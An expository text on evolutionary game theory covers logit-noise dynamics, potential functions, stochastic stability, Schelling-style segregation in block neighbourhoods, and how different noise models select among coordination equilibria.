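Under the logit rule, the long-run distribution doesn't depend on the starting state. In a game with a potential function, a short formula gives the share of time the population spends in each state in the long run. At low noise, the population is almost always in a state where the potential is highest, even if best response would have kept it somewhere else.

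### The stationary formula

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, who set out the theory of potential functions in 1996, distinguish an exact potential, which changes by as much as the mover's utility, from an ordinal one, which only has to change in the same direction. Chauhan and colleagues find ordinal potentials for versions of Schelling's model in which households trade places, for example on networks where every home has the same number of neighbours. An ordinal potential is enough to prove that improving moves must end, but it doesn't determine the long-run probabilities, because if Φ is an ordinal potential then so is Φ³, and the formula would give different probabilities for each.

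With an exact potential Φ, the long-run probability of state x is

π(x) = e^(Φ(x)/T) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(Φ/T) over all states, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof compares each move with its reverse. Suppose that a player's move leads from x to y and changes her utility by d. In state x, the process offers her this move with some probability, and in state y it offers her the reverse move with the same probability. (In a city, this is one divided by the number of households times the number of vacancies.) She accepts the move with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)) and the reverse with probability 1/(1 + e^(d/T)), and the first is e^(d/T) times the second. Because d = Φ(y) − Φ(x), it follows that

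π(x) · P(x → y) = π(y) · P(y → x),

where P(x → y) is the chance of going from x to y in one step. This property is called detailed balance. It means that in the long run the process goes from x to y exactly as often as from y to x. Each state therefore gains as much probability from every other state as it loses to it, so π stays the same from step to step. A process that can reach every state has only one such distribution.

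The road game provides a check. Its potential is 1 when the drivers match and 0 when they don't. At T ≈ 0.455, e^(1/T) is 9, so LL, LR, RL and RR have weights 9, 1, 1 and 9. The probabilities are therefore 45% for LL, 10% for a mismatch and 45% for RR, as before.

Auletta and colleagues point out that physicists call this process Glauber dynamics. Physicists start from the distribution and construct a process that produces it, while game theorists start from the players' choices. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) writes the weight as e^(−βΦ), where β is 1/T. The minus sign is there because Φ measures costs in that paper, so low values are good.

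State x is e^((Φ(x) − Φ(y))/T) times as likely as state y. If x has the higher potential, this ratio grows without limit as T goes to 0. In the limit, the states with the highest potential are therefore equally likely, and all other states have probability zero. Economists call the states with positive probability in this limit stochastically stable.

In the ten-player coordination game, Φ is 135 at all-A, 90 at all-B and 48 at the lowest point between them. All-A is therefore e^(45/T) times as likely as all-B, which is a factor of 90 at T = 10 and about 8,100 at T = 5. The low point affects how long the population takes to move between the equilibria, but not this ratio.

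For any two-action game of this kind, the potential of all-A minus that of all-B is the number of pairs times

[u(A,A) − u(B,A)] − [u(B,B) − u(A,B)].

This is positive exactly when q is below 1/2, so low noise selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the stag hunt, everyone gathers in that equilibrium, and the population spends nearly all its time there even if it started out hunting.

### Equilibria that are rare in the long run

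At low noise, only the equilibria with the highest potential are fairly likely in the long run. Grauwin and colleagues mistakenly suggest in their working paper that every equilibrium of the best-response process should be.

The working paper starts from the correct result that a state's long-run probability is one divided by its mean return time. The return time is the number of steps until the process is next in the state, so it is one step if nobody moves. At low noise, a population at an equilibrium nearly always stays there for the next step, and the working paper infers from this that the mean return time is short.

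But the mean return time also includes the rare occasions when the population leaves for another equilibrium and takes a very long time to come back. In the ten-player game at T = 5, a population at all-B has a 97% chance of still being there after the next step. Its mean return time is nevertheless about 8,500 steps, so all-B has a long-run probability of only about 0.01%.

### When Schelling's model has a potential function

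To apply the formula to a city, we need an exact potential for the whole map. Grauwin and colleagues obtain one by dividing the city into separate blocks, so that a household's neighbours are exactly the other households in its block. These blocks, known as bounded neighbourhoods, could represent census areas or school districts.

Let v(R, G) be the utility of a red household with R red and G green neighbours, and let w(R, G) be the utility of a green household with the same neighbours. The block model has a potential function if, for all R and G,

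v(R, G) − v(R, G + 1) = w(R, G) − w(R + 1, G).

The left side is the utility a red household loses when one more green household moves in, and the right side is the utility a green household loses when one more red household moves in. The potential of a map is the sum of the utilities that its households have on arrival when they move into an empty city one at a time. The condition guarantees that this sum doesn't depend on the order of arrival.

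Real preferences may not satisfy this condition. Grauwin and colleagues cite American surveys in which Black respondents favoured mixed neighbourhoods and white respondents favoured all-white ones. But if utility depends only on the number of like neighbours, both sides of the equation are zero, so the condition holds whatever the two groups prefer. In a block without vacancies, the number of like neighbours determines the number of unlike ones, so every utility function can be written in terms of like neighbours alone.

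The blocks matter because overlapping neighbourhoods, like those on Schelling's board, usually rule out a potential function. Suppose that homes B and C are next to each other and home A is far away. Red households live at A and C, and B is vacant. Not counting each other, B has three red and four green neighbours, and C has five red and two green. Utility is stair-like with a threshold of one half, and home A gives a red household utility a. Now consider three moves:

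1. The household at A moves to B, where four of its eight neighbours are red. Its utility changes by 1 − a.
2. The household at C, which was content, moves to A. Its utility changes by a − 1.
3. The household at B now has three red neighbours out of seven, so it is discontented. It moves to C and gains 1.

The movers have gained 1 in total, but the map has the same colours in the same places as before. If the two households repeat the three moves, each returns to its original home and the total gain is 2. A potential function would have to rise by 2 and also return to its original value, so none exists. In a block, B and C would have the same neighbours apart from each other, so the gains and losses would cancel.

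Grauwin and colleagues prove that, when neighbourhoods overlap and households move into vacancies, a potential function exists only if utility is linear in the numbers of red and green neighbours. An extra neighbour of a given colour then adds the same utility whoever else lives nearby. For other utility functions, they compromise by dividing the city into blocks in two ways, so that the blocks of one division straddle those of the other. A household's utility is the sum of its utilities in its two blocks, and the potential is the sum of the potentials for the two divisions.

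Stair-like utility with a threshold of one half satisfies the condition for blocks. An extra green neighbour makes a red household discontented only if it had equal numbers of red and green neighbours before, and an extra red neighbour has the same effect on a green household in the same situation. To find the potential, let the larger group in each block arrive first. Each of its members has utility 1 on arrival, and each member of the other group has utility 0. A block with R red and G green households therefore contributes max(R, G), and the total is

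Φ = Σ max(R, G) = constant + ½ Σ |R − G|,

where the sums run over all blocks.

This potential is closely related to the dissimilarity index, a standard measure of segregation that the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Duncan proposed in 1955. When each group has N households, the index is D = Σ |R − G| / (2N), and the potential is N(1 + D). D is 0 if every block is evenly split and 1 if no block contains both groups, so low noise selects the most segregated maps by this measure.

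The result depends on the threshold being one half. With a threshold of two thirds, a red household with two red neighbours and one green neighbour is content, and another green neighbour would make it discontented. A green household with the same three neighbours is already discontented, so another red neighbour causes it no further loss. The two losses differ, so the condition fails. The condition does hold if households require a certain number of like neighbours instead of a certain share.

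### A city with two blocks

A small example shows how noise can select a different outcome from best response. A city has two blocks of eight homes, with eight red households, seven green households and one vacancy. Utility depends on the number of like neighbours and peaks at three, which is what a household has in an evenly split block:

| Like neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
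| Utility | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | m + ¾(1 − m) | m + ½(1 − m) | m + ¼(1 − m) | m |
| Utility at m = 0.5 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

Suppose m is 0.5 and the city starts mixed, with four red and four green households in the full block and four red and three green in the other. Four households of one colour in a block contribute 0 + 1/3 + 2/3 + 1 = 2 to the potential Φ, and three contribute 1, so Φ = 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7.

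The city cannot leave this mixed pattern under either best-response rule. A red household that moved from the full block to the vacancy would have four like neighbours, and its utility would fall from 1 to 0.875. A green household would have three like neighbours in either block, so its move is neutral and only changes which block has the vacancy. Moves within the block that has the vacancy are also neutral. Nobody moves under the strict rule, while the non-strict rule allows these neutral moves, so the city keeps changing from one mixed map to another forever.

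Under the logit rule, a red household sometimes accepts the loss of 1/8. At T = 0.1, it does so 22% of the time when it gets the offer. This one mistake opens a path on which every further move is an improvement:

| Full block | Block with the vacancy | Mover's gain | Potential Φ | Number of maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 red, 4 green | 4 red, 3 green | (start) | 7 | 39,200 |
| 5 red, 3 green | 3 red, 4 green | −0.125 | 6.875 | 31,360 |
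| 3 red, 5 green | 5 red, 2 green | 0.208 | 7.083 | 18,816 |
| 6 red, 2 green | 2 red, 5 green | 0.083 | 7.167 | 9,408 |
| 2 red, 6 green | 6 red, 1 green | 0.417 | 7.583 | 3,136 |
| 7 red, 1 green | 1 red, 6 green | 0.292 | 7.875 | 896 |
| 1 red, 7 green | 7 red | 0.625 | 8.5 | 128 |
| 8 red | 7 green | 0.5 | 9 | 16 |

After the mistake, five red households would gain by moving back and three green ones would gain by moving on. If everyone followed best response from here, the city would segregate with probability 3/8, because once a green household has moved, every improving move leads toward segregation.

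The barrier between two equilibria is the smallest total fall in potential on any path from one to the other. The barrier from the mixed city to the segregated one is only 0.125. The way back must pass through the maps with a potential of 6.875, because a red household has to change blocks for the city to enter or leave the mixed pattern. The barrier in this direction is 9 − 6.875 = 2.125. The barriers differ by 2, which is also the difference in potential between the two cities.

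At any noise level, a particular segregated map is e^(2/T) times as likely as a particular mixed one. But there are 39,200 mixed maps and only 16 segregated ones, if households of the same colour are interchangeable. The mixed maps together are therefore more likely when e^(2/T) is below 39,200/16 = 2,450, which means when T is above 2/ln 2,450, or about 0.26. The table gives the long-run share of time in each kind of city:

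| Noise level T | Mixed | In between | Segregated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 52.2% | 43.0% |
| 0.256 | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 66% | 0.7% |

More generally, if n maps all have potential Φ, their combined weight is n · e^(Φ/T), so the most likely kind of city is the one with the highest Φ + T ln n. Physicists call ln n the entropy. As T rises, the deciding factor shifts from the potential to the number of maps. This trade-off persists in bigger cities because the potential and the entropy both grow roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

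### How strong must the preference for a majority be?

If the blocks are full and the groups are the same size, we can calculate how large m, the utility of having only like neighbours, must be for low noise to select segregation.

Suppose that each household has H neighbours, where H is odd, and let n = (H + 1)/2, so a block has 2n homes. As in the example, utility rises in equal steps from 0 with no like neighbours to 1 with n − 1, then falls in equal steps to m with 2n − 1. (Grauwin and colleagues' working paper prints a slightly different utility function, but its formula for the potential matches this one.)

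In an evenly split block, the n households of each colour arrive to utilities spaced evenly from 0 to 1. These add up to n/2 per colour, so the block contributes n. In a block of one colour, the first n households again contribute n/2, and the other n contribute

nm + (1 − m)(n − 1)/2.

The one-colour block therefore has the higher potential if this second contribution exceeds n/2. Rearranging gives m(n + 1)/2 > 1/2, or

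m > 1/(n + 1) = 2/(H + 3).

The threshold is 0.2 with seven neighbours and about 0.08 with 23. A block's potential is always highest when the block is evenly split or all one type, because the potential first falls and then rises as the block moves away from an even split.

Vacancies also matter in a small city. In the two-block example, the potential is 7 for the mixed city and 7 + 4m for the segregated one, so the segregated city has the higher potential for any m above zero. If a green household filled the vacancy, the potentials would be 8 and 7 + 5m, and the threshold would return to 0.2.

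The threshold also disappears if H is even and utility peaks when exactly half of the neighbours are alike. Suppose a full block has h + K red and h − K + 1 green households, where h = H/2, and a red household replaces a green one. The newcomer has h + K like neighbours, K above the peak, and its utility is 1 − (1 − m)K/h. The household that left had h − K like neighbours, K below the peak, and its utility was 1 − K/h. The block's potential therefore rises by mK/h. If m is above zero, the first step toward a one-colour block, at K = 0, leaves the potential unchanged, and every later step raises it. The critical value of m is thus zero, as Grauwin and colleagues found in the version of their paper published in 2012. The working paper incorrectly describes it as negative.

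The two cases differ because a household doesn't count itself as a neighbour. In a block with four red and four green households, everyone has three like neighbours and four unlike ones. If the peak is at three, this is ideal, and a household that joins four others of its colour overshoots the peak by one. Only a large enough m makes up for the overshoot. One neighbour matters less in a larger block, so the threshold 2/(H + 3) shrinks toward zero.

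Grauwin and colleagues also simulated a city of 900 homes with 24 neighbours per home, with the peak at exactly one half. They ran each setting 200 times at T = 0.1 and measured the average share of like households among the eight nearest homes:

| m | Separate blocks | Overlapping neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
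| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Segregation sets in gradually as m rises above zero, partly because of entropy. There are about 5.2 million ways to fill a block of 25 homes with 13 red and 12 green households, but only one way to fill it with 25 red households. At T = 0.1, one-colour blocks are more likely than evenly mixed ones only when m is above about 0.24, although unevenly mixed blocks become common at lower m.

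The city with overlapping neighbourhoods has no potential function, so the formula doesn't apply to it, but it also segregates as m rises. The main difference is that its segregated areas are larger. At m = 0.5, the share of like households among the nearest 108 homes was 0.81 with overlapping neighbourhoods and 0.60 with separate blocks. Red and green blocks are scattered at random in the city with separate blocks, because nothing draws blocks of the same colour together.

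With a symmetric peak (m = 0), low noise doesn't produce segregation in the block model. But on Pancs and Vriend's ring, neutral moves led to complete segregation even with symmetric preferences. Grauwin and colleagues attribute the difference to how agents move on the ring, which has no fixed addresses.

### Why the selected state can be bad for everyone

As in the stag hunt, the state with the highest potential need not have the highest welfare U, the sum of everyone's utility. Grauwin and colleagues explain that the potential adds up the utility each household had when it arrived, while welfare adds up the households' utilities once everyone has settled. The potential therefore leaves out how later arrivals affect the households already there.

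In the two-block city at m = 0.5, welfare is 14 out of a possible 15 when the city is mixed, but 8.375 when it is segregated. The average household has a utility of 0.93 in the mixed city and 0.56 in the segregated one, which low noise selects. When the first red household on the path moves, most of the loss falls on its neighbours, and the mover ignores their losses under the logit rule. The mover loses only 0.125, while the three red households it leaves behind each lose 1/3 and the four households it joins each lose 1/8, a total of 1.5 for the neighbours.

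Low noise selects the states with the highest welfare when utility is linear in the numbers of red and green neighbours and the two groups affect each other equally. Each pair of neighbours then contributes to the utility of both members but only once to the potential, so the potential Φ is half of the welfare U, up to a constant. Grauwin and colleagues prove that in the block model this is the only case in which the potential is proportional to welfare.

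They also conclude that Schelling's stair-like utility leads to segregation at the expense of welfare, but they wrongly count everyone in an evenly split block as content. In a block with K households of each colour, each household has K − 1 like neighbours and K unlike ones, so its utility is 0 under their own definition. Everyone in a completely segregated city has utility 1, so in this case low noise does select a state with the highest possible welfare.

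When utility is spiked, a small change in preferences can change welfare sharply. In full blocks of eight, suppose a household has utility 1 with exactly three like neighbours and 0 otherwise. Low noise then selects evenly split blocks, where everyone has utility 1. If households want exactly four like neighbours instead, a block can satisfy households of at most one colour. Every block with at least five households of one colour has the same potential, and low noise makes all arrangements made up of such blocks equally likely. Average utility across these arrangements is only about 0.38.

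*Competition between collective and individual dynamics* (Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues, 2008) studies what happens when movers take some account of their effect on others. The model has a single group of agents, whose utility depends only on the share of homes occupied in their block, not on the share of like neighbours. Utility has the asymmetric peak, so a half-full block is ideal. Half of the city's homes are occupied, so everyone could have utility 1 if the agents spread out evenly.

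When agents are selfish and noise is low, they crowd into some blocks and leave the others empty. In an example with m = 0.5 and 36 blocks, 20 blocks are 90% full and 16 are empty, so each agent has a utility of 0.6. The even distribution, with every block half full, has a low potential because the utility of each new arrival rises from 0 to 1 as a block fills to that point, averaging 1/2. Later arrivals have a utility between 1 and m, which raises the average.

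To represent a tax on harm to others, the model replaces the mover's own gain d in the logit rule with

d + α(ΔU − d),

where ΔU is the change in total welfare and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0 agents are selfish, and at α = 1 they respond only to total welfare. Since Φ changes by d and U changes by ΔU, the earlier proof still works, with (1 − α)Φ + αU in place of Φ.

A partial tax can be enough to reach the best outcome. At low noise, the even distribution returns once α exceeds 1/(3 − 2m), which is 1/3 at m = 0 and 1/2 at m = 0.5. But if m is above 2/3, a small tax has no effect. At m = 0.8, the agents' utility starts to rise only when α reaches 0.2, and the even distribution returns at about 0.71.

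The same method applies to the two-block city. With the tax, the quantity that low noise maximises is 7 + 7α for the mixed city and 9 − 0.625α for the segregated one. Low noise therefore selects the mixed city when α is above about 0.26, so movers need to pay for only about a quarter of the harm they do to others. In simulations with overlapping neighbourhoods, Grauwin and colleagues found that a tax of one fifth of the harm considerably reduced segregation in some cases.

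To set such a tax, a government would need to know how each move affects everyone's utility. Grauwin and colleagues therefore propose a simpler tax that requires knowing only the composition of each block. A household pays θ times the amount by which its share of like neighbours exceeds one half. With asymmetrically peaked utility, this has the same effect as lowering m by θ/2. When the peak is at exactly one half and the critical value of m is zero, a tax of θ = 2m is just enough to remove the advantage of one-colour blocks.

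## Do other kinds of noise also remove the dependence, and do they select the same outcome?

Many kinds of noise remove the dependence on the starting state, but they don't all lead to the same outcome. The ergodicity argument applies to any fixed rule that always gives every move a positive probability and sometimes lets players stay put. The equilibrium that the long-run distribution favours at low noise depends on the relative probabilities of different mistakes.

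Some kinds of noise don't give every move a positive probability. Suppose each player chooses a best response to a small random sample of the population rather than to all of it. In a mixed population, an unrepresentative sample can lead a player to the worse action. But when everyone plays A, every sample contains only A-players, so nobody switches, and the same is true of B. Both equilibria are therefore still absorbing, and the starting state still affects which one the population reaches.

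Sampling can even create another stable state, in which players often fail to coordinate. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) shows that this can happen when some players rely on a few observations and others know exactly what the population is doing. In *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026), players who sample also make logit errors. A large population then has a single equilibrium if each player observes one other player, but it can have several if the samples are larger.

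### Counting mistakes

The best-known alternative to logit noise is the uniform mistake, which Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob and, separately, Peyton Young introduced in 1993. A player who revises chooses a best response with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε, however much the mistake lowers her payoff.

We can find the equilibrium that small ε selects by counting mistakes. In the ten-player game, when there are exactly four A-players, play can reach either equilibrium without further mistakes. Getting to that state takes four mistakes from all-B and six from all-A, so the chance of escape is of order ε⁴ from all-B and ε⁶ from all-A. When ε is small, the population therefore spends nearly all its time at all-A.

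If players revise one at a time, all-A is exactly ((1 − ε)/ε)² times as likely as all-B in the long run. On the way from all-B to all-A, the first four steps are mistakes whose reverses are best responses, and the last six are best responses whose reverses are mistakes. Each of the first four steps divides the ratio by (1 − ε)/ε and each of the last six multiplies it by the same factor, which leaves two factors. The ratio is 81 at ε = 0.1 and 9,801 at ε = 0.01.

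The economist Glenn Ellison defines an equilibrium's radius as the number of mistakes needed to leave its basin, and its coradius as the largest number needed to reach it from anywhere else. An equilibrium whose radius exceeds its coradius is the only stochastically stable one. All-A has radius 6 and coradius 4, so it meets this condition.

With more than two equilibria, this test can be inconclusive, and Young's method of trees replaces it. A tree for a given equilibrium has one arrow from every other equilibrium, arranged so that following the arrows always leads to the given one. Each arrow requires some number of mistakes, and the tree's total is the sum over its arrows. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if one of its trees has the lowest total of all the trees. In the ten-player game, each tree has a single arrow, which requires 4 mistakes for all-A and 6 for all-B.

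Uniform mistakes also select segregation in the city with two blocks, at least when m is 0.5, because it takes one mistake to move from the mixed city to the segregated one and six to move back.

### Where uniform and logit noise disagree

Under logit noise, each mistake counts in proportion to the utility the player loses by making it. In the ten-player game, escaping all-B takes four mistakes, with losses of 18, 13, 8 and 3, a total of 42. Escaping all-A takes six, with losses of 27, 22, 17, 12, 7 and 2, a total of 87. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2017), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, represent the difficulty of escape with a triangle whose base is the share of players who must make a mistake and whose height is the utility lost in the first mistake. The difficulty is the length of the base under uniform mistakes and the area of the triangle under logit noise.

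Both kinds of noise select all-A here, as does any rule under which the probability of a mistake depends only on the payoff it loses and mistakes with larger losses are no more likely. Four of the mistakes needed to leave all-A can each be paired with a mistake out of all-B that loses less (27 with 18, 22 with 13, 17 with 8, and 12 with 3), and leaving all-A takes two more mistakes besides. Sandholm proved in 2010 that all such rules select the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-action games of this kind.

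*Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games* (Staudigl, 2011) shows that the agreement fails when two different populations play against each other. Suppose 100 shops and 200 customers choose between payment systems A and B. When c customers use A, a shop gains (c − 70)/100 by using A instead of B. When s shops use A, a customer gains (s − 60)/100 by using A instead of B. All-A and all-B are strict equilibria.

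Starting from all-B, 60 shops must adopt A by mistake before customers are willing to follow. Mistakes by 70 customers would also be enough. Starting from all-A, mistakes by 40 shops are enough, so uniform noise selects all-B.

But logit noise selects all-A, because the mistakes needed to leave it bring larger losses. A shop that drops A while all 200 customers use it loses 1.3, for a total of 52 over 40 such mistakes. A shop that drops B while every customer uses B loses only 0.7, for a total of 42 over 60 mistakes.

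### Can suitably chosen noise select any equilibrium?

The counting method assumes that mistakes are equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, find this hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that mistakes are experiments, because people who already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment.

In their example, two players earn 8 each if both choose action 1 and 6 each if both choose action 2. If they differ, the one who chose action 1 earns 0 and the other earns 4. Action 2 is the best response once more than 40% of the others choose it. Leaving all-1 therefore takes mistakes by about 40% of the population, compared with about 60% for leaving all-2. Uniform noise selects all-2, although everyone earns more at all-1.

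Bergin and Lipman then let the probability of a mistake be εᵃ in the basin of all-1 and ε elsewhere. The chance of leaving all-1 is now of order ε^(0.4aN), where N is the population size, while the chance of leaving all-2 is still of order ε^(0.6N). If a is above 1.5, all-1 is harder to leave and is selected instead of all-2.

The same exponent reverses the result in the ten-player game when a is above 1.5, because 4a then exceeds 6. With a = 2 and ε = 0.01, players in the basin of all-B make a mistake once in 10,000 revisions instead of once in 100, and all-B becomes roughly 10,000 times as likely as all-A.

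Their theorem applies to any stationary distribution of the process without noise, which in the ten-player game means any split of probability between all-A and all-B. With suitable mistake rates that all go to zero, the long-run distribution of the noisy process approaches that stationary distribution. This holds for nearly any account of how mistakes move the population. Vanishing noise therefore narrows down the outcomes only if we restrict how mistake rates differ between states.

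The mistake rates must shrink at different speeds for this to work. If mistakes in the basin of all-B are always five times rarer than elsewhere, all-A is still about 15 times as likely as all-B at ε = 0.01, and this ratio grows without limit as ε falls.

None of this brings back dependence on the starting state, because the long-run distribution is still unique at any fixed positive rates. But Bergin and Lipman cite a result by Blume for rates that change with experience, where players experiment less in a state the more often they have been there. If experimentation falls quickly enough, several long-run outcomes are possible again, because a state the population visits often early on can become very hard to leave.

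Some recent models build in unequal rates. Firms in *Evolving Rules* (2025) sometimes choose the wrong output and sometimes the wrong rule for choosing output, and the second kind of mistake can vanish faster than the first. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026), players explore less when they expect to do well. Learning selects the equilibria in which the worst-off player does as well as possible if every player's exploration responds to payoffs in the same way, but it can select other equilibria if the responses differ between players.

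### Deriving mistakes from payoffs

Bergin and Lipman conclude that modellers need to explain why mistakes occur. The logit rule has such an explanation, since it follows from unobserved motives with an extreme-value distribution. Normally distributed motives give the probit rule instead, under which players accept large losses much less often. With logit noise at T = 0.1 and probit noise of the same standard deviation, a player accepts a loss of 0.1 about 27% of the time under logit and 29% under probit. She accepts a loss of 1 about once in 22,000 offers under logit and about once in 57 million under probit.

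At low noise, the difficulty of a mistake that costs d is proportional to d under logit and to d²/2 under probit. The two rules can therefore select different equilibria. Suppose there are only 100 customers, and a shop now gains (c − 30)/100 from using A. A customer gains 3(s − 75)/100, so customers have more at stake than shops. The table applies Staudigl's formulas to both versions and gives the difficulty of leaving each equilibrium:

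| Noise | 100 shops, 200 customers | 100 shops, 100 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | all-B (60 to leave all-B, 40 to leave all-A) | all-B (30 to leave all-B, 25 to leave all-A) |
| Logit | all-A (42 to leave all-B, 52 to leave all-A) | all-B (22.5 to leave all-B, 17.5 to leave all-A) |
| Probit | all-A (9.0 to leave all-B, 9.3 to leave all-A) | all-A (3.3 to leave all-B, 5.5 to leave all-A) |

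In the version with 100 customers, the cheapest way out of all-B under logit is for 75 shops to lose 0.3 each, and the cheapest way out of all-A is for 25 shops to lose 0.7 each. Squaring the losses makes each mistake out of all-A more than five times as difficult as each mistake out of all-B, which outweighs the difference in numbers. (Under probit, it is slightly cheaper still if some customers make mistakes too.)

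Staudigl extends risk dominance to two populations by multiplying, for each equilibrium, the number of shops and the number of customers that would have to leave it before the other side wanted to follow. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. In the version with 200 customers, this is all-A, because 40 × 130 is greater than 60 × 70. In large populations, logit noise always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in this sense. Uniform noise is sure to do so if the populations are the same size, and probit noise is sure to if the two sides also have equal stakes.

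In both versions of the game, shops prefer A when half the customers use each system, but customers prefer B when half the shops use each system. When everyone prefers the same action against an even split, the exact form of the noise matters much less. Nax and Newton (2021), in *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, use a general version of this condition. All-A is generalised risk dominant if, for any two states such that every player uses A in at least one of them, each player's total payoff from A across the two states is at least as high as the total from her best alternatives.

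If an equilibrium passes this test, it is stochastically stable under any noise that makes mistakes with larger payoff losses no more likely than those with smaller losses. This remains true when players reason ahead, even if some expect the others to keep their current actions while others expect them to play best responses, or best responses to best responses. If some players choose entirely at random, the result can fail and several outcomes can be stable.

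Payoffs can also influence which mistakes people make. Hwang and Rey-Bellet study a bargaining game in which two populations make demands on a fixed sum. Under ordinary logit noise, the long-run convention is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If players experiment only with demands that would benefit them as the convention, the long-run division is more equal, because some transitions away from an equal split depend on mistakes by the side that would lose, and players no longer make those mistakes.

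### When several players revise at once

*The logit-response dynamics* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2010) shows that even with logit noise, the population may not end up at the state with the highest potential if the game has no exact potential or if several players revise at the same time.

The payment game with one shop and one customer illustrates the first problem. The stakes are the same as in the version with 100 of each. The shop gains 0.7 from A if the customer uses A and loses 0.3 otherwise, while the customer gains 0.75 from A if the shop uses A and loses 2.25 otherwise. This game has a weighted potential, which changes by the full gain when the shop switches and by a third of the gain when the customer does. The potential is 0.225 at all-B and 0.175 at all-A. Yet logit noise selects all-A, because the smallest mistake that leaves all-B loses 0.3, while the smallest that leaves all-A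 loses 0.7. With 100 shops and 100 customers, logit noise selects all-B, because three times as many shops must make a mistake to leave all-B as to leave all-A.

*On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2016) illustrates the second problem with a game in which two players earn 1 each unless both choose B, in which case they earn nothing. The players could be two flatmates, at least one of whom must stay in to receive a parcel, with B meaning to go out. If both plan to stay in, each is indifferent about going out. If they reconsider one at a time, the share of time the flat is empty goes to zero as the noise vanishes. If they sometimes reconsider together, both may decide to go out without either making a mistake. When the next to revise is equally likely to be the first flatmate, the second or both, the flat is empty about 3% of the time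 as the noise goes to zero, although the state in which both are out has the lowest potential and isn't an equilibrium.

Logit noise does settle on equilibria if two conditions hold:

- The game is weakly acyclic, meaning that from every state some sequence of best responses by single players leads to a strict equilibrium.
- Every player sometimes gets to revise alone, whatever else happens.

Under these conditions, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer prove that all stochastically stable states are strict equilibria. Their proof uses trees whose arrows now connect all states. Each arrow is labelled with its loss, the total utility that the revising players give up. Suppose the tree with the smallest total loss led to a state that is not a strict equilibrium. Best responses lead from that state to some strict equilibrium, and the arrows for these moves have zero loss. Adding them to the tree and removing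 the old arrows out of the states they pass through, including the strict equilibrium, gives a new tree. The old arrow out of the strict equilibrium had a positive loss, because leaving a strict equilibrium always requires a mistake. The new tree therefore has a smaller total loss, which contradicts the assumption.

By the theorem, logit noise favours strict equilibria over non-strict ones in such games. Without weak acyclicity, it may not. In another of their examples, best responses circulate forever among four non-strict equilibria, and a fifth equilibrium is strict. A mistake that lowers the player's payoff by x leads from the four to the strict one, and a mistake that lowers it by y leads back. If x is greater than y, the population spends nearly all its time among the four non-strict equilibria.

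The 2016 paper also corrects the 2010 paper's claim of convergence to equilibria in every best-response potential game, a class that includes the flatmates' game. The claim holds if all equilibria in pure actions are strict. For symmetric two-action games in which players want to match, such as the ten-player game, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer showed that selection of the state with the highest potential doesn't depend on who revises when.

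### Players who muddle through

All the rules so far start from best responses and add mistakes. *Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994) models players who don't calculate best responses. Occasionally, a player compares her recent payoff, which includes a random shock, with a fixed aspiration. If the payoff falls short, she abandons her action and copies a randomly chosen member of the population. Very rarely, she picks the opposite of that member's action.

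In this model, a population can leave an equilibrium after a single rare mutation, because ordinary disappointments and imitation can then lead other players to switch. The long-run outcome depends on how often players abandon each action. When a share k of the population plays X, let g_X(k) be the probability that a player who reviews X abandons it, and let g_Y(k) be the probability that a player who reviews Y abandons it. In a large population with rare mutations, the long-run outcome is all-X if the average of ln g_Y(k) over k from 0 to 1 is greater than the average of ln g_X(k), and all-Y if it is smaller.

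This rule sometimes selects the equilibrium with the higher payoff even when the other one is risk dominant. Suppose the chances of abandoning an action are as follows:

| | Everyone else plays X | Everyone else plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player uses X | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Player uses Y | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In between, the chances change in proportion to k. X does better than Y only when more than about 56% of the population plays X, so all-Y has the larger basin and uniform mistakes would select all-Y. But players almost never abandon X when everyone plays it. The average of the logarithm is −1.00 for Y and −1.17 for X, so muddling selects all-X. With 100 players, all-X is tens of millions of times as likely as all-Y.

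Binmore and Samuelson explain the difference with an image from Drew Fudenberg and Christopher Harris. A population with uniform mistakes jumps over a basin, so only the basin's width matters. A muddling population has to swim upstream through it, so the strength of the current matters too. The current also matters under logit noise, but logit noise depends on the difference between two payoffs, while muddling depends on the ratio between two probabilities of giving up. When the equilibrium with the higher payoff is also risk dominant, muddling selects it too.

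### Attitudes to risk

Selection can also change when the noise stays the same but players evaluate uncertain payoffs differently. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the expected payoff of an action with

(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)],

where R is the payoff against a randomly drawn opponent. Players with β above zero like risk, and players with β below zero avoid it. As β approaches 0, the formula approaches the ordinary expected payoff.

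In one of their examples, two players earn 4 each if both choose action 1 and 3 each if both choose action 2. If they choose different actions, the one who chose action 1 earns 0 and the other earns 2. Action 1 offers the highest payoff, but action 2 is safer. In the long run, risk-neutral players all end up choosing action 2 under both uniform and logit noise, but players who like risk enough all end up choosing action 1.

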